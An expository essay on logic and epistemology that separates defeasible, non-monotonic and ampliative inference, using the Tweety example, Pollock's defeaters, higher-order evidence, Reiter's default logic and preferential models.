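# Defeasible, non-monotonic and ampliative reasoning as three ways of classifying inference

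## Inference, entailment and the three distinctions

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists use the terms defeasible, non-monotonic and ampliative to classify inferences. A conclusion is defeasible if further information could take away its support. A logic is non-monotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions. An inference is ampliative if its conclusion has content that its premises lack. The terms are easy to confuse because most textbook examples of reasoning from incomplete information fit all three descriptions, and most textbook proofs fit none. Recent work on artificial intelligence often comes close to treating them as names for one property. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of how language models revise conclusions, treats defeasible reasoning as inherently non-monotonic. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) presents three separate spectra but puts each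 kind of inference at the same end of all three.

The three terms apply to different kinds of thing, though. To explain how, we need a few ideas from logic, beginning with the difference between someone drawing a conclusion and a conclusion following from its premises.

### Inference and entailment

An inference is a step in which a reasoner, such as a person or a program, comes to accept a conclusion on the basis of premises. Entailment is a relation between sentences that holds whether or not anybody has thought about them. Some sentences entail another if it is impossible for all of them to be true and the other false. The axioms of arithmetic, for example, entail many theorems that nobody will ever infer.

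Ordinary usage blurs inference and entailment. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, for instance, "K entails X" and "one may correctly infer X from K" appear as two ways of putting the same point. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argued that this is a mistake. On his account, reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, by dropping them as well as adding them, while logical principles concern only what follows from what. Take modus ponens, the principle that "p" and "if p then q" together imply "q". Suppose someone believes that the bakery opens every weekday and that today is a weekday. These beliefs entail that the bakery is open, but she arrives to find the shutters down. Modus ponens does not require her to believe that the bakery is open anyway. She would probably do well to give up one of her two original beliefs, but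 that advice does not come from modus ponens either. In Harman's view, even the advice to avoid inconsistency has exceptions, since someone who sees no easy way out of a contradiction should sometimes put up with it and try to keep it isolated.

So modus ponens has no exceptions, but the corresponding advice to a reasoner, "believe whatever your beliefs entail", has many. Harman gives several more exceptions. Minds are finite, so a person who filled her memory with consequences of her beliefs, such as 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, would be wasting it. A conjunction of beliefs can be improbable even if each belief is probable. And a sensible person believes that at least one of her beliefs is false, even though her beliefs then cannot all be true.

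There is also a gap in the other direction, which Lewis Carroll illustrated with a story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts A and B, and accepts that if A and B are true then Z is true, but it won't accept Z. Achilles gets it to agree to one further principle after another, and it still refuses. In Harman's reading, no number of premises produces a conclusion unless the reasoner is also ready to draw it.

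Harman suspected that logic had some special role in reasoning, but he admitted that he could not say what it was, and he did not claim to have shown that logic is irrelevant. Critics have replied that the connection is much closer than he allowed. The three distinctions depend only on the weaker claim that a fact about what follows from what is not in itself a fact about what anyone should conclude or go on believing.

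### Validity and consequence relations

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, by Restall, Beall and Sagi (2024), gives this example: if university fees are high, only the rich will enrol; the fees are high; so only the rich will enrol. Someone who thinks scholarships would solve the problem will reject the first premise but can still agree that the argument is valid, because validity guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are.

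Logicians make "guarantees" precise by looking for counterexamples. A model is a mathematical structure that fixes what the non-logical words in a language refer to, and so which sentences are true. An argument is valid if no model makes its premises true and its conclusion false. On this definition, validity depends on the form of the sentences. "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, therefore Peter is Greg's cousin" cannot lead from truth to falsehood, but only because of what "cousin" means, and Restall and colleagues report that many philosophers therefore decline to call it deductively valid. Anyone who asks whether a conclusion has more content than its premises has to decide first which entailments count, because the answer for the cousin argument depends on that decision.

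A consequence relation states, for every set of premises in some language, which conclusions follow from that set. If X is a set of premises, logicians write Cn(X) for the set of everything that follows from X. The logician Alfred Tarski proposed conditions that any such relation might have to meet, among them these two:

- X ⊆ Cn(X): the premises themselves are among the things that follow from them.
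- Cn(Cn(X)) = Cn(X): drawing consequences from the consequences yields nothing new.

Even these have opponents. Some philosophers reject the second because, in reasoning with vague words, many small, harmless steps can lead to an absurd conclusion.

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, defines one consequence relation, and there are many others. A rule that pairs sets of premises with conclusions they merely make plausible also defines a consequence relation, in the broad sense used in non-monotonic logic. A consequence relation covers every possible set of premises, including sets from which nobody will ever reason, whereas an inference is one step from one set.

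### Deduction, induction and abduction

Philosophers usually divide inferences into three kinds. In a deductive inference, the premises entail the conclusion. For example, Kelly cannot be both at home and at work, and Kelly is at home, so Kelly is not at work.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Igor Douven defines an inductive inference as one that rests purely on statistical data. In his example, the premises are that 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French and that Louise is a Flemish college student. The conclusion is that Louise speaks both languages. It could be false even if both premises are true, because she might belong to the other 4 per cent.

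In abduction, or inference to the best explanation, the reasoner accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals. You know that Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone tells you that she has just seen them jogging together, and you conclude that they have made up. No statistics about rows and joggers come into it. (The word has an older sense, due to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, in which abduction is the business of coming up with hypotheses in the first place.)

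The border between induction and abduction is not sharp. A person who has seen many gray elephants and none of any other color may conclude that all elephants are gray. This looks like induction, but Douven classes it as abduction if she draws the conclusion because it would best explain what she has seen. He also notes that Harman treated induction in general as a special type of abduction. Restall and colleagues use "inductive" for any argument whose premises make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The three distinctions do not depend on where the border lies, because induction and abduction, unlike deduction, can both lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

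Douven adds that induction and abduction are both ampliative and both violate monotonicity. He illustrates the violation by adding to the jogging story the premise that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. This premise provides another good explanation for their jogging together, so the conclusion that they are friends again may no longer be warranted.

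### The story of Tweety

Computer scientists usually make the same point with the example of a bird. Someone tells you that Tweety is a bird, and you conclude that Tweety flies. Then you learn that Tweety is a penguin, and you take the conclusion back. Nothing you heard earlier was wrong, since Tweety is still a bird and birds do usually fly.

The example was already well known in August 1982, when the computer scientist John McCarthy drafted *A Bird Can Fly*. He was answering Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who had just used the example in his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to cast doubt on mathematical logic as a language for common sense. Stating the rule accurately is difficult. "All birds can fly" is false, and so is "All birds except ostriches can fly." Repairing it means adding penguins, dead birds, birds with casts on their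 wings, and then exceptions nobody has thought of yet, which can therefore hardly be part of everybody's common sense. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

McCarthy's own solution starts from a single axiom: a bird can fly unless something prevents it. Deduction alone yields only that a bird can fly unless it can't, which is nearly useless, so McCarthy added a rule of conjecture called circumscription. Roughly, a program using this rule assumes that nothing is prevented from flying unless the known facts require it. Suppose the facts are that ostriches, penguins and dead things cannot fly, that Joe is an ostrich and that Tweety (in McCarthy's version) is a canary. The program can deduce that Joe cannot fly, and it conjectures that Tweety can. Somebody can later add a new obstacle to the list, but it blocks the conclusion about Tweety only if there is evidence that it applies to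 Tweety. According to McCarthy's draft of December 1982, Minsky's doubts extended to non-monotonic logic as well.

Later researchers often preferred to express the bird rule as a default rule, which has the form "if A, conclude B unless there is information to the contrary". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) connects such rules with generic sentences like "birds fly", which people still accept even though they know that penguins can't fly.

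### Three questions about one bird

The conclusion that Tweety flies is defeasible because it can lose its support even though its premise remains true. The premise was that Tweety is a bird. Learning that Tweety is a penguin doesn't make this false, but it no longer supports the conclusion that Tweety flies. If Tweety turned out to be a goldfish, the conclusion would also lose its support, but only because the premise was false, which can happen even with a flawless proof. Defeasibility therefore concerns a conclusion together with a reasoner's support for it. Accordingly, the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) mentions reasoners, who draw a conclusion defeasibly when they reserve the right to retract it on learning more.

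A consequence relation is non-monotonic if adding premises can remove conclusions. Under the same default rule about birds, "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird" alone, but not from "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" together. Both facts about the relation hold at once, whether or not anyone learns something or changes their mind.

A single inference is not enough to tell us whether a consequence relation is monotonic. To show that a relation is non-monotonic, we need only one case in which adding premises removes a conclusion. To show that it is monotonic, we have to prove that this never happens, whatever premises we start with and whatever we add. The same step can also belong to relations of both kinds. "If it rains, the street gets wet; it rains; so the street gets wet" is valid in classical logic, which is monotonic, and is also accepted in most of the non-monotonic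 logics that people built to handle the Tweety example. Monotonicity is a property of the whole relation, so we have to know which relation is in use before we can ask whether it is monotonic.

An inference is ampliative if its conclusion goes beyond the content of its premises. Tweety could be a bird that never leaves the ground even though birds usually fly. The premises "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly" therefore do not entail that Tweety flies, and on the usual reading the inference is ampliative. We can establish this without considering how anyone would respond to learning about penguins, but the classification does depend on how the premises are written. If "all birds fly" replaces "birds usually fly", the conclusion adds nothing to the premises, and a penguin refutes a premise instead of defeating the conclusion. The conclusion also adds nothing if we use McCarthy's axiom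 and add the premise that nothing prevents Tweety from flying, because we are then stating as a premise what was previously a conjecture.

The Tweety inference is defeasible, non-monotonic and ampliative, and people have long inferred one of these properties from another. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn, and said that this makes any logic of defaults non-monotonic. He was inferring a property of a logic from a property of beliefs, which is plausible but not automatic. Christian Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, describes non-monotonic logics as formal models of defeasible reasoning, and a model need not share every property of what it models.

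There is a quick argument that the three distinctions must always classify an inference the same way. If the premises entail the conclusion, nothing one could learn would make the conclusion false while the premises stayed true, so it seems that neither new information nor an added premise could remove the conclusion's support. If the premises do not entail the conclusion, the premises could be true and the conclusion false, and a reasoner who learned that she was in such a situation would have to retract the conclusion. If this argument works, all three distinctions depend only on whether the premises entail the conclusion.

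I think most of the appeal of treating them as one comes from something like this argument, and both halves of it have gaps.

 

In Harman's cases, the reasoner has grounds for not accepting a conclusion even though the entailment is never in doubt. This makes it less obvious that a conclusion can lose its support only by turning out false or resting on a false premise, as the claim about entailment assumes. Contradictory premises also raise a problem for this assumption, because classical logic derives every sentence from a contradiction, and someone reasoning from such premises wants to conclude less than the premises entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-monotonic logic counts this kind of reasoning as defeasible too.

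The half of the argument about conclusions that the premises do not entail treats a claim about what a reasoner should do as a claim about what a consequence relation contains. A conclusion that might be false can still follow when premises are added. Whether it does depends on how one chooses to define the consequence relation.

According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the formal study of defeasible reasoning and the field of non-monotonic logic are "often taken to be coextensive", and the entry also classes the Tweety inference as ampliative. But Tweety is only one example, and researchers chose it because it shows all three properties at once, so it can't settle whether they always go together. If they don't, someone who sees a reasoning system withdraw a conclusion has the answer to only one of the three questions, and must still work out what each answer would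 tell them about the system.

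## What makes a conclusion defeasible

A vase looks red to you, so you conclude that it is red. Then you notice that it stands under a red lamp. The vase still looks red, so your premise is still true, but it now gives you little reason to think the vase is red. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock classifies the ways a conclusion can lose its support while its premises remain true, and much later work on argumentation builds on his classification.

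### Reasons and defeaters

A conclusive reason entails its conclusion. For example, "The vase is red and chipped" is a conclusive reason to believe that the vase is red. *Justification and Defeat* calls all other reasons prima facie reasons, also known as defeasible reasons. They create a presumption in favor of their conclusions that further information can overturn. That the vase looks red is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red.

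Pollock distinguishes defeasible from deductive arguments by whether a reasoner can rationally reject the conclusion while still accepting all the premises. Only defeasible arguments allow this. Suppose someone has seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan, she has to drop the conclusion, but she can still believe that every swan she saw earlier was white.

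The black swan is a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to deny the conclusion. A rebutting defeater can itself be defeasible. If an ornithologist, Herbert, tells her that not all swans are white, his testimony also rebuts her conclusion, even though ornithologists are sometimes wrong.

The red lamp, by contrast, gives you a reason to doubt that the vase would not look red unless it were red. It gives you no reason to think that the vase is some other color, because, as Pollock (2001) points out in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, red things look red under red light too. He writes P ⊗ Q for the denial of "P would not be true unless Q were true", or more briefly "P does not guarantee Q". An undercutting defeater for the step from P to Q is any reason to believe P ⊗ Q.

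The two kinds of defeater differ in how they affect what you should believe. If the potter tells you that she glazed the vase blue, you have a reason to believe that it isn't red. If you learn only about the lamp, you should suspend judgment. The lamp affects only the inference from how the vase looks. If a catalog also lists the vase as red, the lamp doesn't weaken that reason, whereas the potter's remark counts against the conclusion however you reached it.

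### How a conclusion comes back

Now suppose that Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the step from Herbert's remark to "not all swans are white". If that remark was your only reason to doubt that all swans are white, you can reasonably believe it again. Simon has told you nothing about swans, so your reason for believing it is the same one you had at the start.

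Pollock first tries a simple rule for such cases, under which an argument is defeated if and only if some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its steps. Nothing attacks Simon's argument, so it is undefeated. It therefore defeats Herbert's argument, so the argument about swans is undefeated after all.

A conclusion can remain justified because a defeater for it was itself defeated, even if the reasoner never gave the conclusion up. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, which describes his reasoning program, Pollock imagines that an object called Fred looks red to him. Someone tells him that he is now wearing blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. That would normally be a reason to think that Fred had changed color, but the glasses undercut that reason, so he should still conclude that Fred is red. He knew about the glasses before Fred looked blue, so he never had to stop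 believing that Fred was red.

The simple rule fails when arguments defeat each other. For example, you are in a windowless room when Jones tells you that it is raining and Smith tells you that it isn't, and you think them equally reliable. Each argument is attacked by the other, so there is no unattacked argument from which to start applying the rule. Pollock therefore considers every way of marking the arguments "defeated" or "undefeated" that fits the rule. Here there are two, one in which only the argument for rain is undefeated and one in which only the argument against it is. An argument counts as undefeated only if it is marked undefeated in every such case. Neither argument is, so you should form no belief about whether it is raining.

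An argument can supply its own defeater. In an example from Pollock, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, and people generally tell the truth, so apparently the elephant is pink. But Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If you accept the conclusion, you lose your reason for it, and if you reject it, you lose your reason for distrusting Robert. There is no consistent way to mark this part of the reasoning as defeated or undefeated, so the revised account leaves it unmarked and you don't accept that the elephant is pink. Pollock objects that Reiter's default logic has no solution for such a case, so Robert's remark would undermine every unrelated argument the reasoner had.

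### Fallible and probable conclusions

A conclusion that might be wrong is fallible but not necessarily defeasible, although people often use "defeasible" loosely for both. Modgil and Prakken (2013) give an example in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. You believe that John was in Holland Park this morning and that Holland Park is in London, so you conclude that John was in London. Then Jan tells you that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Your conclusion was fallible, but it can be false only if one of your premises is, so it is not defeasible relative to those premises.

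A conclusion is defeasible relative to particular premises. Perhaps you believe that John was in Holland Park because you thought you saw him there while jogging. The conclusion that he was in London is defeasible relative to the premise that you seemed to see him, because Jan's story is evidence against the conclusion but not against the premise.

Conversely, a conclusion can be defeasible even though it could not have been false. Suppose a mathematician tells you that 7,919 is prime, and you believe her. The number is necessarily prime. But if you learn that she was guessing, you lose your reason for believing it, although it is still true that she told you so. If entailment only requires that the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, then her remark entails that 7,919 is prime, as does any other remark. Entailment in this sense doesn't rule out defeat, because your reason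 for believing the conclusion depended on her reliability and not on the entailment.

A defeasible conclusion is also more than a probable one, although usage varies. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, applies "defeasible" to statements that are likely or usually true but occasionally false, and reasons with them without numbers. On Pollock's account, high probability is not enough to make a conclusion acceptable. Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which must win. Your ticket will almost certainly lose. But you have an equally good argument that each of the other tickets will lose, and together these arguments conflict with the fact that one ticket will win. They defeat one another, like the reports of Jones and Smith, so you may conclude that your ticket is very unlikely to win but not that it will lose.

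Pollock also argues that support does not combine like probability when an argument has many premises. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people which of two products they prefer, and she is justified to degree .99 in believing each of her 100 records. She reports that 79 of the 100 said they preferred A. If the records are independent and support works like probability, her support for all of them together is .99 to the power of 100, or about .37, and she could not justifiably report her result. In his 2001 paper, Pollock holds that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step, which would leave her support at .99. A defender of probabilities could reply that .37 is about right, because with a 1 per cent chance of error in each record she should expect roughly one mistake, and "about 79" would be a safer report than "79".

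### Uncertain premises and uncertain steps

The Holland Park example illustrates a division within the computer science literature. According to *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2009), some systems locate all the uncertainty in the premises and use only deductive steps, so an attack on an argument must target a premise. In others the premises are secure but some steps are risky, so an attack must target a risky step or its conclusion. Gerard Vreeswijk called the first approach "plausible reasoning", meaning sound reasoning on an uncertain basis, and kept "defeasible reasoning" for the second, which is unsound but rational reasoning on a solid basis.

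Prakken combines the two. In his framework, an argument is strict if it uses only deductive rules and defeasible if it uses at least one rule whose conclusion holds only presumably. It is firm if all its premises are beyond challenge and plausible if at least one is open to challenge. This gives four combinations:

| | All premises beyond challenge (firm) | Some premise open to challenge (plausible) |
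|---|---|---|
| **Deductive steps only (strict)** | A proof from the axioms of arithmetic | John was in Holland Park, which is in London, so he was in London |
| **At least one risky step (defeasible)** | The vase looks red to me, so it is red (if nobody can challenge how it looks to me) | A friend says that the vase looked red to her, so it is red (if she may be misremembering) |

An opponent can attack an argument in three ways: by rebutting its conclusion, by undercutting a step, or by undermining a premise, as Jan did when he placed John in Amsterdam. Only rebutting and undercutting show that the conclusion is defeasible in the sense used here.

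Modgil and Prakken consider a proposal to avoid defeasible steps by giving the jogger who saw John an unstated premise, "my senses were working normally". Her step could then be deductive, and Jan's story would attack the premise. They answer that some researchers have found that such rewriting gives counterintuitive results, and that people do in fact jump to conclusions and consider objections afterwards. The second point shows only that defeasible steps are a natural way to describe how people reason. A better reply is that the jogger needs some ground for the added premise. Usually her only ground is that nothing seemed wrong, and inferring from this that nothing was wrong is itself a defeasible step.

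### A narrow and a wide sense

The term "defeasible" came into philosophy from the law. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a claim to have a contract can fail even if the facts satisfy the standard definition of a contract, because judges have to allow for exceptional circumstances. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm later applied the idea to perception. Robert Koons recounts this history in *Defeasible Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entry opens with a definition that covers both uses, calling reasoning defeasible when the argument is "rationally compelling but not deductively valid".

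Koons then reports that recent work usually reserves the term "defeasible reasoning" for inferences from rough generalizations that permit exceptions, as when someone infers what will happen from what normally happens. This leaves out analogy, scientific induction and inference to the best explanation. He admits that the exclusion is somewhat artificial and attributes it to the rudimentary state of formal work on those kinds of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on non-monotonic logic uses the wider sense, which covers all inferences that a reasoner might have to retract, including generalizations from samples and reliance on experts.

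The two senses disagree about real cases, and a distinction drawn by Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, shows where. They describe three ways in which an individual can fail to fit a generalization:

- If people can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car, Bob is a counterexample and the generalization is false.
- If every student has a unique ID number, and Alice's record shows someone else's, the record contains an error.
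- If students have no salary, and Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary, Eve is an exception. Both the generalization and the description of Eve are correct.

People still accept that "birds fly" even though penguins are an exception, but a single black swan is a counterexample that makes "all swans are white" false. The inference to "all swans are white" is therefore defeasible in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, and a test built only from rules with exceptions would not include any inferences like it.

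### New information and further thought

A conclusion can also lose its support without new information, when you reason further from what you already know. Suppose you conclude that the library will be open on Monday because it is open most Mondays. You also know that it closes on public holidays, that Monday is the first of May, and that the first of May is a public holiday. When you put these facts together, you drop the conclusion.

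Pollock calls reasoning synchronically defeasible if new information can defeat its conclusions and diachronically defeasible if further reasoning alone can do so. His earlier description of OSCAR swaps the two labels. Diderik Batens's terms in *A General Characterization of Adaptive Logics* (2001) are harder to confuse. External dynamics, which he traces to non-monotonic consequence relations, are changes due to new premises. Internal dynamics are changes that occur while the premises stay the same.

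Batens argues that much of internal dynamics is unavoidable, even if you could have thought about the holiday sooner. A positive test for a consequence relation is a procedure that returns "yes" after finitely many steps whenever a conclusion follows from some premises. Classical logic has a positive test, because a systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one. It has no corresponding test for "no", because a search that hasn't yet found a proof might find one at the next step or run forever.

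Suppose a conclusion A follows from your premises only if B is derivable from them and C is not. A default rule has this form, since you may apply it only in the absence of information to the contrary. You may be able to derive B, but in general you can't establish that C is underivable, because no test for underivability works in every case. All you can sensibly do is presume that C is underivable, accept A, and be ready to withdraw A if you later derive C. Batens allows that particular cases may have a criterion for deciding whether C is derivable, and that a sensible person will then use it unless the effort far outweighs the harm of a mistake.

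Pollock uses the same mathematical fact to distinguish two standards. A conclusion is justified if it is undefeated by the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would be undefeated by all the reasoning possible from the same starting point. Further reasoning can change which conclusions are justified, but not which are warranted. No program that reasons defeasibly in a language as rich as first-order logic can produce all and only the warranted conclusions. A program that waits until a conclusion is guaranteed to be warranted will never reach some of the warranted ones. A program that instead acts on what is currently justified will sometimes do things it would have avoided with more time to reason.

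### Valid steps and drugged reasoners

Whether a deduction can be defeasible depends on what "defeasible" means. If it means compelling but not deductively valid, no deduction can be defeasible. Philosophers disagree about whether a deduction can be defeasible in a second sense, in which a conclusion can lose its support while the premises stand.

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a volunteer in an experiment who is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and is asked what follows. She correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull, because if he were, he would be a fierce one. Then the experimenters tell her that they put a drug in her coffee. It affects 80 per cent of people, who almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling clear-headed. She is in fact one of the other 20 per cent, and her reasoning was flawless.

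Christensen argues that she should no longer be confident. It would be unreasonable for her to bet heavily on her answer, and if the puzzle had been about the dose for a critically ill patient, it would be wrong for her to write the prescription without asking someone to check it. She also can't reason that she must be immune because her answer is correct, since she has watched videos of other volunteers insisting on absurd answers with the same assurance. Someone who knew only that she had taken the drug would give her answer about a one in five chance of being right. The same goes for ordinary error. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $43, and a friend who is right as often as you are gets $45, Christensen thinks you should become about equally confident in the two answers, even if your arithmetic was perfect.

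On this view, a validly drawn conclusion can be defeated, but the defeater is unusual. The red lamp makes the look of the vase a poor guide to its color for anyone who sees it there, whereas the drug doesn't change the connection between the puzzle and its answer, and a sober friend who knows all the same facts can remain certain. As Christensen puts it, the volunteer has to "bracket" conclusive reasons because she can't trust herself to use them.

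The opposite answer is that deductions are never defeasible. Christensen notes that Pollock himself held that nothing undercuts a deductive reason. Hartry Field defended a related position by defining evidence in terms of what would be credible if we ignored limits on computing power. By that standard, facts about drugs or disagreeing experts are not evidence against a logical truth, although Field accepted that ordinary people should lose confidence when experts disagree with them. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar concession about a person who can't see the subtle mistake in their proof. Christensen believes the point extends to ideal agents, but Schwarz denies this. He holds that an ideal agent doesn't arrive at logical truths by a process of reasoning that could have gone wrong.

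The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents a problem for Christensen's side. The volunteer's evidence entails her answer, and it still does when the news about the drug is added. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, it requires her to believe the answer. If it also requires her to suspend judgment, its requirements are incompatible.

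Some philosophers avoid the problem by dropping the demand that she suspend judgment. On steadfast views, she may keep her answer and dismiss the worry about the drug, which looks dogmatic. On level-splitting views, she should keep her answer while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that she could then work through a long series of puzzles, count each of her answers as correct, and conclude from her excellent record that the drug never affected her.

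That argument relies on a requirement to believe whatever one's evidence entails, which is less secure than the entry suggests. Harman's cases count against it, since people can't see everything that their evidence entails and often shouldn't try. Without the requirement, it is consistent to say that the puzzle entails the answer and that the volunteer has lost her entitlement to rely on it. Defeasibility as defined here concerns the support that a particular reasoner has, so her conclusion was defeasible even though the step was valid. Anyone who uses "support" only for the relation between the puzzle and its answer will say that her conclusion wasn't defeasible, and will need another word for what she lost.

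### Degrees of defeasibility

Some conclusions are harder to defeat than others, partly because some reasons are stronger. If Jones and Smith give conflicting reports about the rain, and you know that Jones is much more reliable, you should believe Jones. Pollock adds that a defeater too weak to defeat a conclusion may still reduce support for it, so Smith's report should leave you somewhat less sure.

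Two conclusions can have equal support now and differ in how easily they would lose it. For example, say there are two jars. The left one holds 90 white balls and 10 black ones. The right one holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it is all white. Someone will draw a ball from each jar, put it back, shake the jar and draw again. Before the first draw, the probability that the second ball will be white is .9 for both jars (for the right jar, .8 × 1 + .2 × .5). If the first ball from each jar is black, the probability for the left jar is still .9, but the probability for the right jar falls to .5 because that jar can't be all white.

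The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of resistance resilience. Roughly, it is 1 minus the largest change in probability that any item on a chosen list of possible information would cause. If the list contains only the color of the first ball, the left jar scores 1. The right jar scores .6, because a white first ball would raise its probability by about .04 but a ball of another color would lower it by .4.

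Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory applies a similar idea to outright belief. Under this theory, a person should believe something outright only if its probability stays above a threshold, such as one half, given any information compatible with its being true. The conclusion about the right jar fails this test because .5 is not above one half. The conclusion about the left jar passes if the color of the first ball is all that anyone could learn, but fails if someone might instead report that at least one of the two balls is black, since the probability that the second is white would then be .09/.19, or about .47. How resistant a conclusion is therefore depends on what information one considers possible.

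## What makes a logic non-monotonic

Monotonicity, unlike defeasibility, has an exact definition that mentions no reasoner. A consequence relation is monotonic if it meets this condition for all sets of premises X and Y and every conclusion A:

- If A follows from X, then A follows from X ∪ Y (everything in X together with everything in Y).

In the notation of Cn, the same condition is that if X ⊆ Y, then Cn(X) ⊆ Cn(Y).

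### Why truth-preserving consequence is monotonic

A model of a set of premises is an interpretation that makes them all true. In classical logic, a conclusion follows from the premises if it is true in every model of them. Adding premises Y to X can only remove models, because every model of X ∪ Y is also a model of X. So if A is true in every model of X, it is also true in every model of X ∪ Y, which means A still follows after Y is added.

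Suppose that all that matters about Tweety is whether it is a bird, whether it is a penguin and whether it flies. Since all penguins are birds, there are six possible worlds. The premise "Tweety is a penguin" leaves two of them, one in which it flies and one in which it doesn't. Tweety is a bird in both, so "Tweety is a bird" follows. If we add that Tweety flies, one world is left, and Tweety is still a bird in it. If we then add that Tweety is not a bird, no world is left to serve as a counterexample, so every sentence follows, including "Tweety is a bird".

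This argument works whenever consequence is defined as truth in all models of the premises, whatever the models are like. A non-monotonic logic must therefore define consequence differently. Default logic adds rules that apply only when certain information is absent. Preferential semantics requires a conclusion to be true only in the most normal models of the premises.

### Tweety in default logic

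In Reiter's default logic, a default rule has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. A reasoner who knows the prerequisite may draw the conclusion if the justification is consistent with what she believes. In a normal default, the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence. The bird rule is a normal default. If Tweety is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies, she may conclude that Tweety flies.

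"Consistent with what she believes" is hard to pin down, because each rule she applies changes what she believes. Reiter's solution was to test whole sets of beliefs. To test a set E:

1. Start with the facts.
2. Add whatever classical logic derives from the sentences collected so far.
3. Add the conclusion of each default rule whose prerequisite is among the collected sentences, unless E contains the negation of its justification.
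4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they yield nothing new.

If the collected sentences are exactly those in E, then E is an extension. An extension is a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given the facts and the rules. The test doesn't construct extensions, because step 3 refers to the finished set E. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, one has to "guess" a set and then verify it.

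Suppose the only default is the bird rule, and the facts are that Tweety is a bird, that all penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. Let E be the set of classical consequences of the facts and "Tweety flies". The prerequisite of the bird rule is one of the facts, and E doesn't contain "Tweety does not fly", so step 3 adds "Tweety flies". The rest of E follows classically, including "Tweety is not a penguin", so E is an extension. The consequences of the facts alone are not an extension, because they don't rule out that Tweety flies, and step 3 would therefore add "Tweety flies", which isn't among them.

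If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the facts entail that Tweety does not fly. Every extension contains what the facts entail, so the bird rule can never apply, and the only extension consists of the classical consequences of the facts. Adding this fourth fact therefore removes the conclusion "Tweety flies", which followed from the first three.

All the non-monotonicity comes from the word "unless" in step 3. A rule may apply only because a certain sentence is absent from E, and new facts can add that sentence.

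If penguins only usually stay on the ground, we replace the fact that no penguin flies with a second normal default, "if Tweety is a penguin, conclude that it does not fly unless there is information to the contrary". Whichever default we apply first blocks the other, so there are two extensions. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever is in at least one extension, and a skeptical reasoner accepts only what is in all of them. The skeptic draws no conclusion about whether Tweety flies, although most people would follow the more specific rule about penguins. Reiter's definition does not include such a preference. The philosopher John Horty later added one by ranking the defaults by priority.

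Some default theories have no extension. Suppose the only rule is "if it is consistent to suppose that the shop is open, conclude that it is closed". A set without "the shop is closed" is not an extension, because the rule would add that sentence. A set that contains the sentence is not one either, because the sentence blocks the rule and nothing else supports it. A theory with only normal defaults always has an extension.

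### Tweety in preferential models

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor developed the other approach in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, building on an idea of the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. They order possible worlds by how normal a reasoner takes them to be. A conclusion follows from a premise if it is true in all the most normal worlds in which the premise is true.

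Here is one way to rank Tweety's six worlds:

| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 (most normal) | Tweety is a bird but not a penguin, and flies; Tweety is not a bird, and flies; Tweety is not a bird, and does not fly |
| 1 | Tweety is a bird but not a penguin, and does not fly; Tweety is a penguin, and does not fly |
| 2 | Tweety is a penguin, and flies |

"Tweety is a bird" is true in four of these worlds. Tweety flies in the most normal of them, which has rank 0, so "Tweety flies" follows. "Tweety is a penguin" is true in only two worlds, with ranks 1 and 2. Tweety does not fly in the rank 1 world, which is the more normal of the two, so "Tweety does not fly" follows.

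Adding the premise "Tweety is a penguin" removed worlds, as it does in classical logic. But it removed the most normal world, so another world became the most normal. That world now counts as a counterexample, which it didn't before because only the most normal worlds count.

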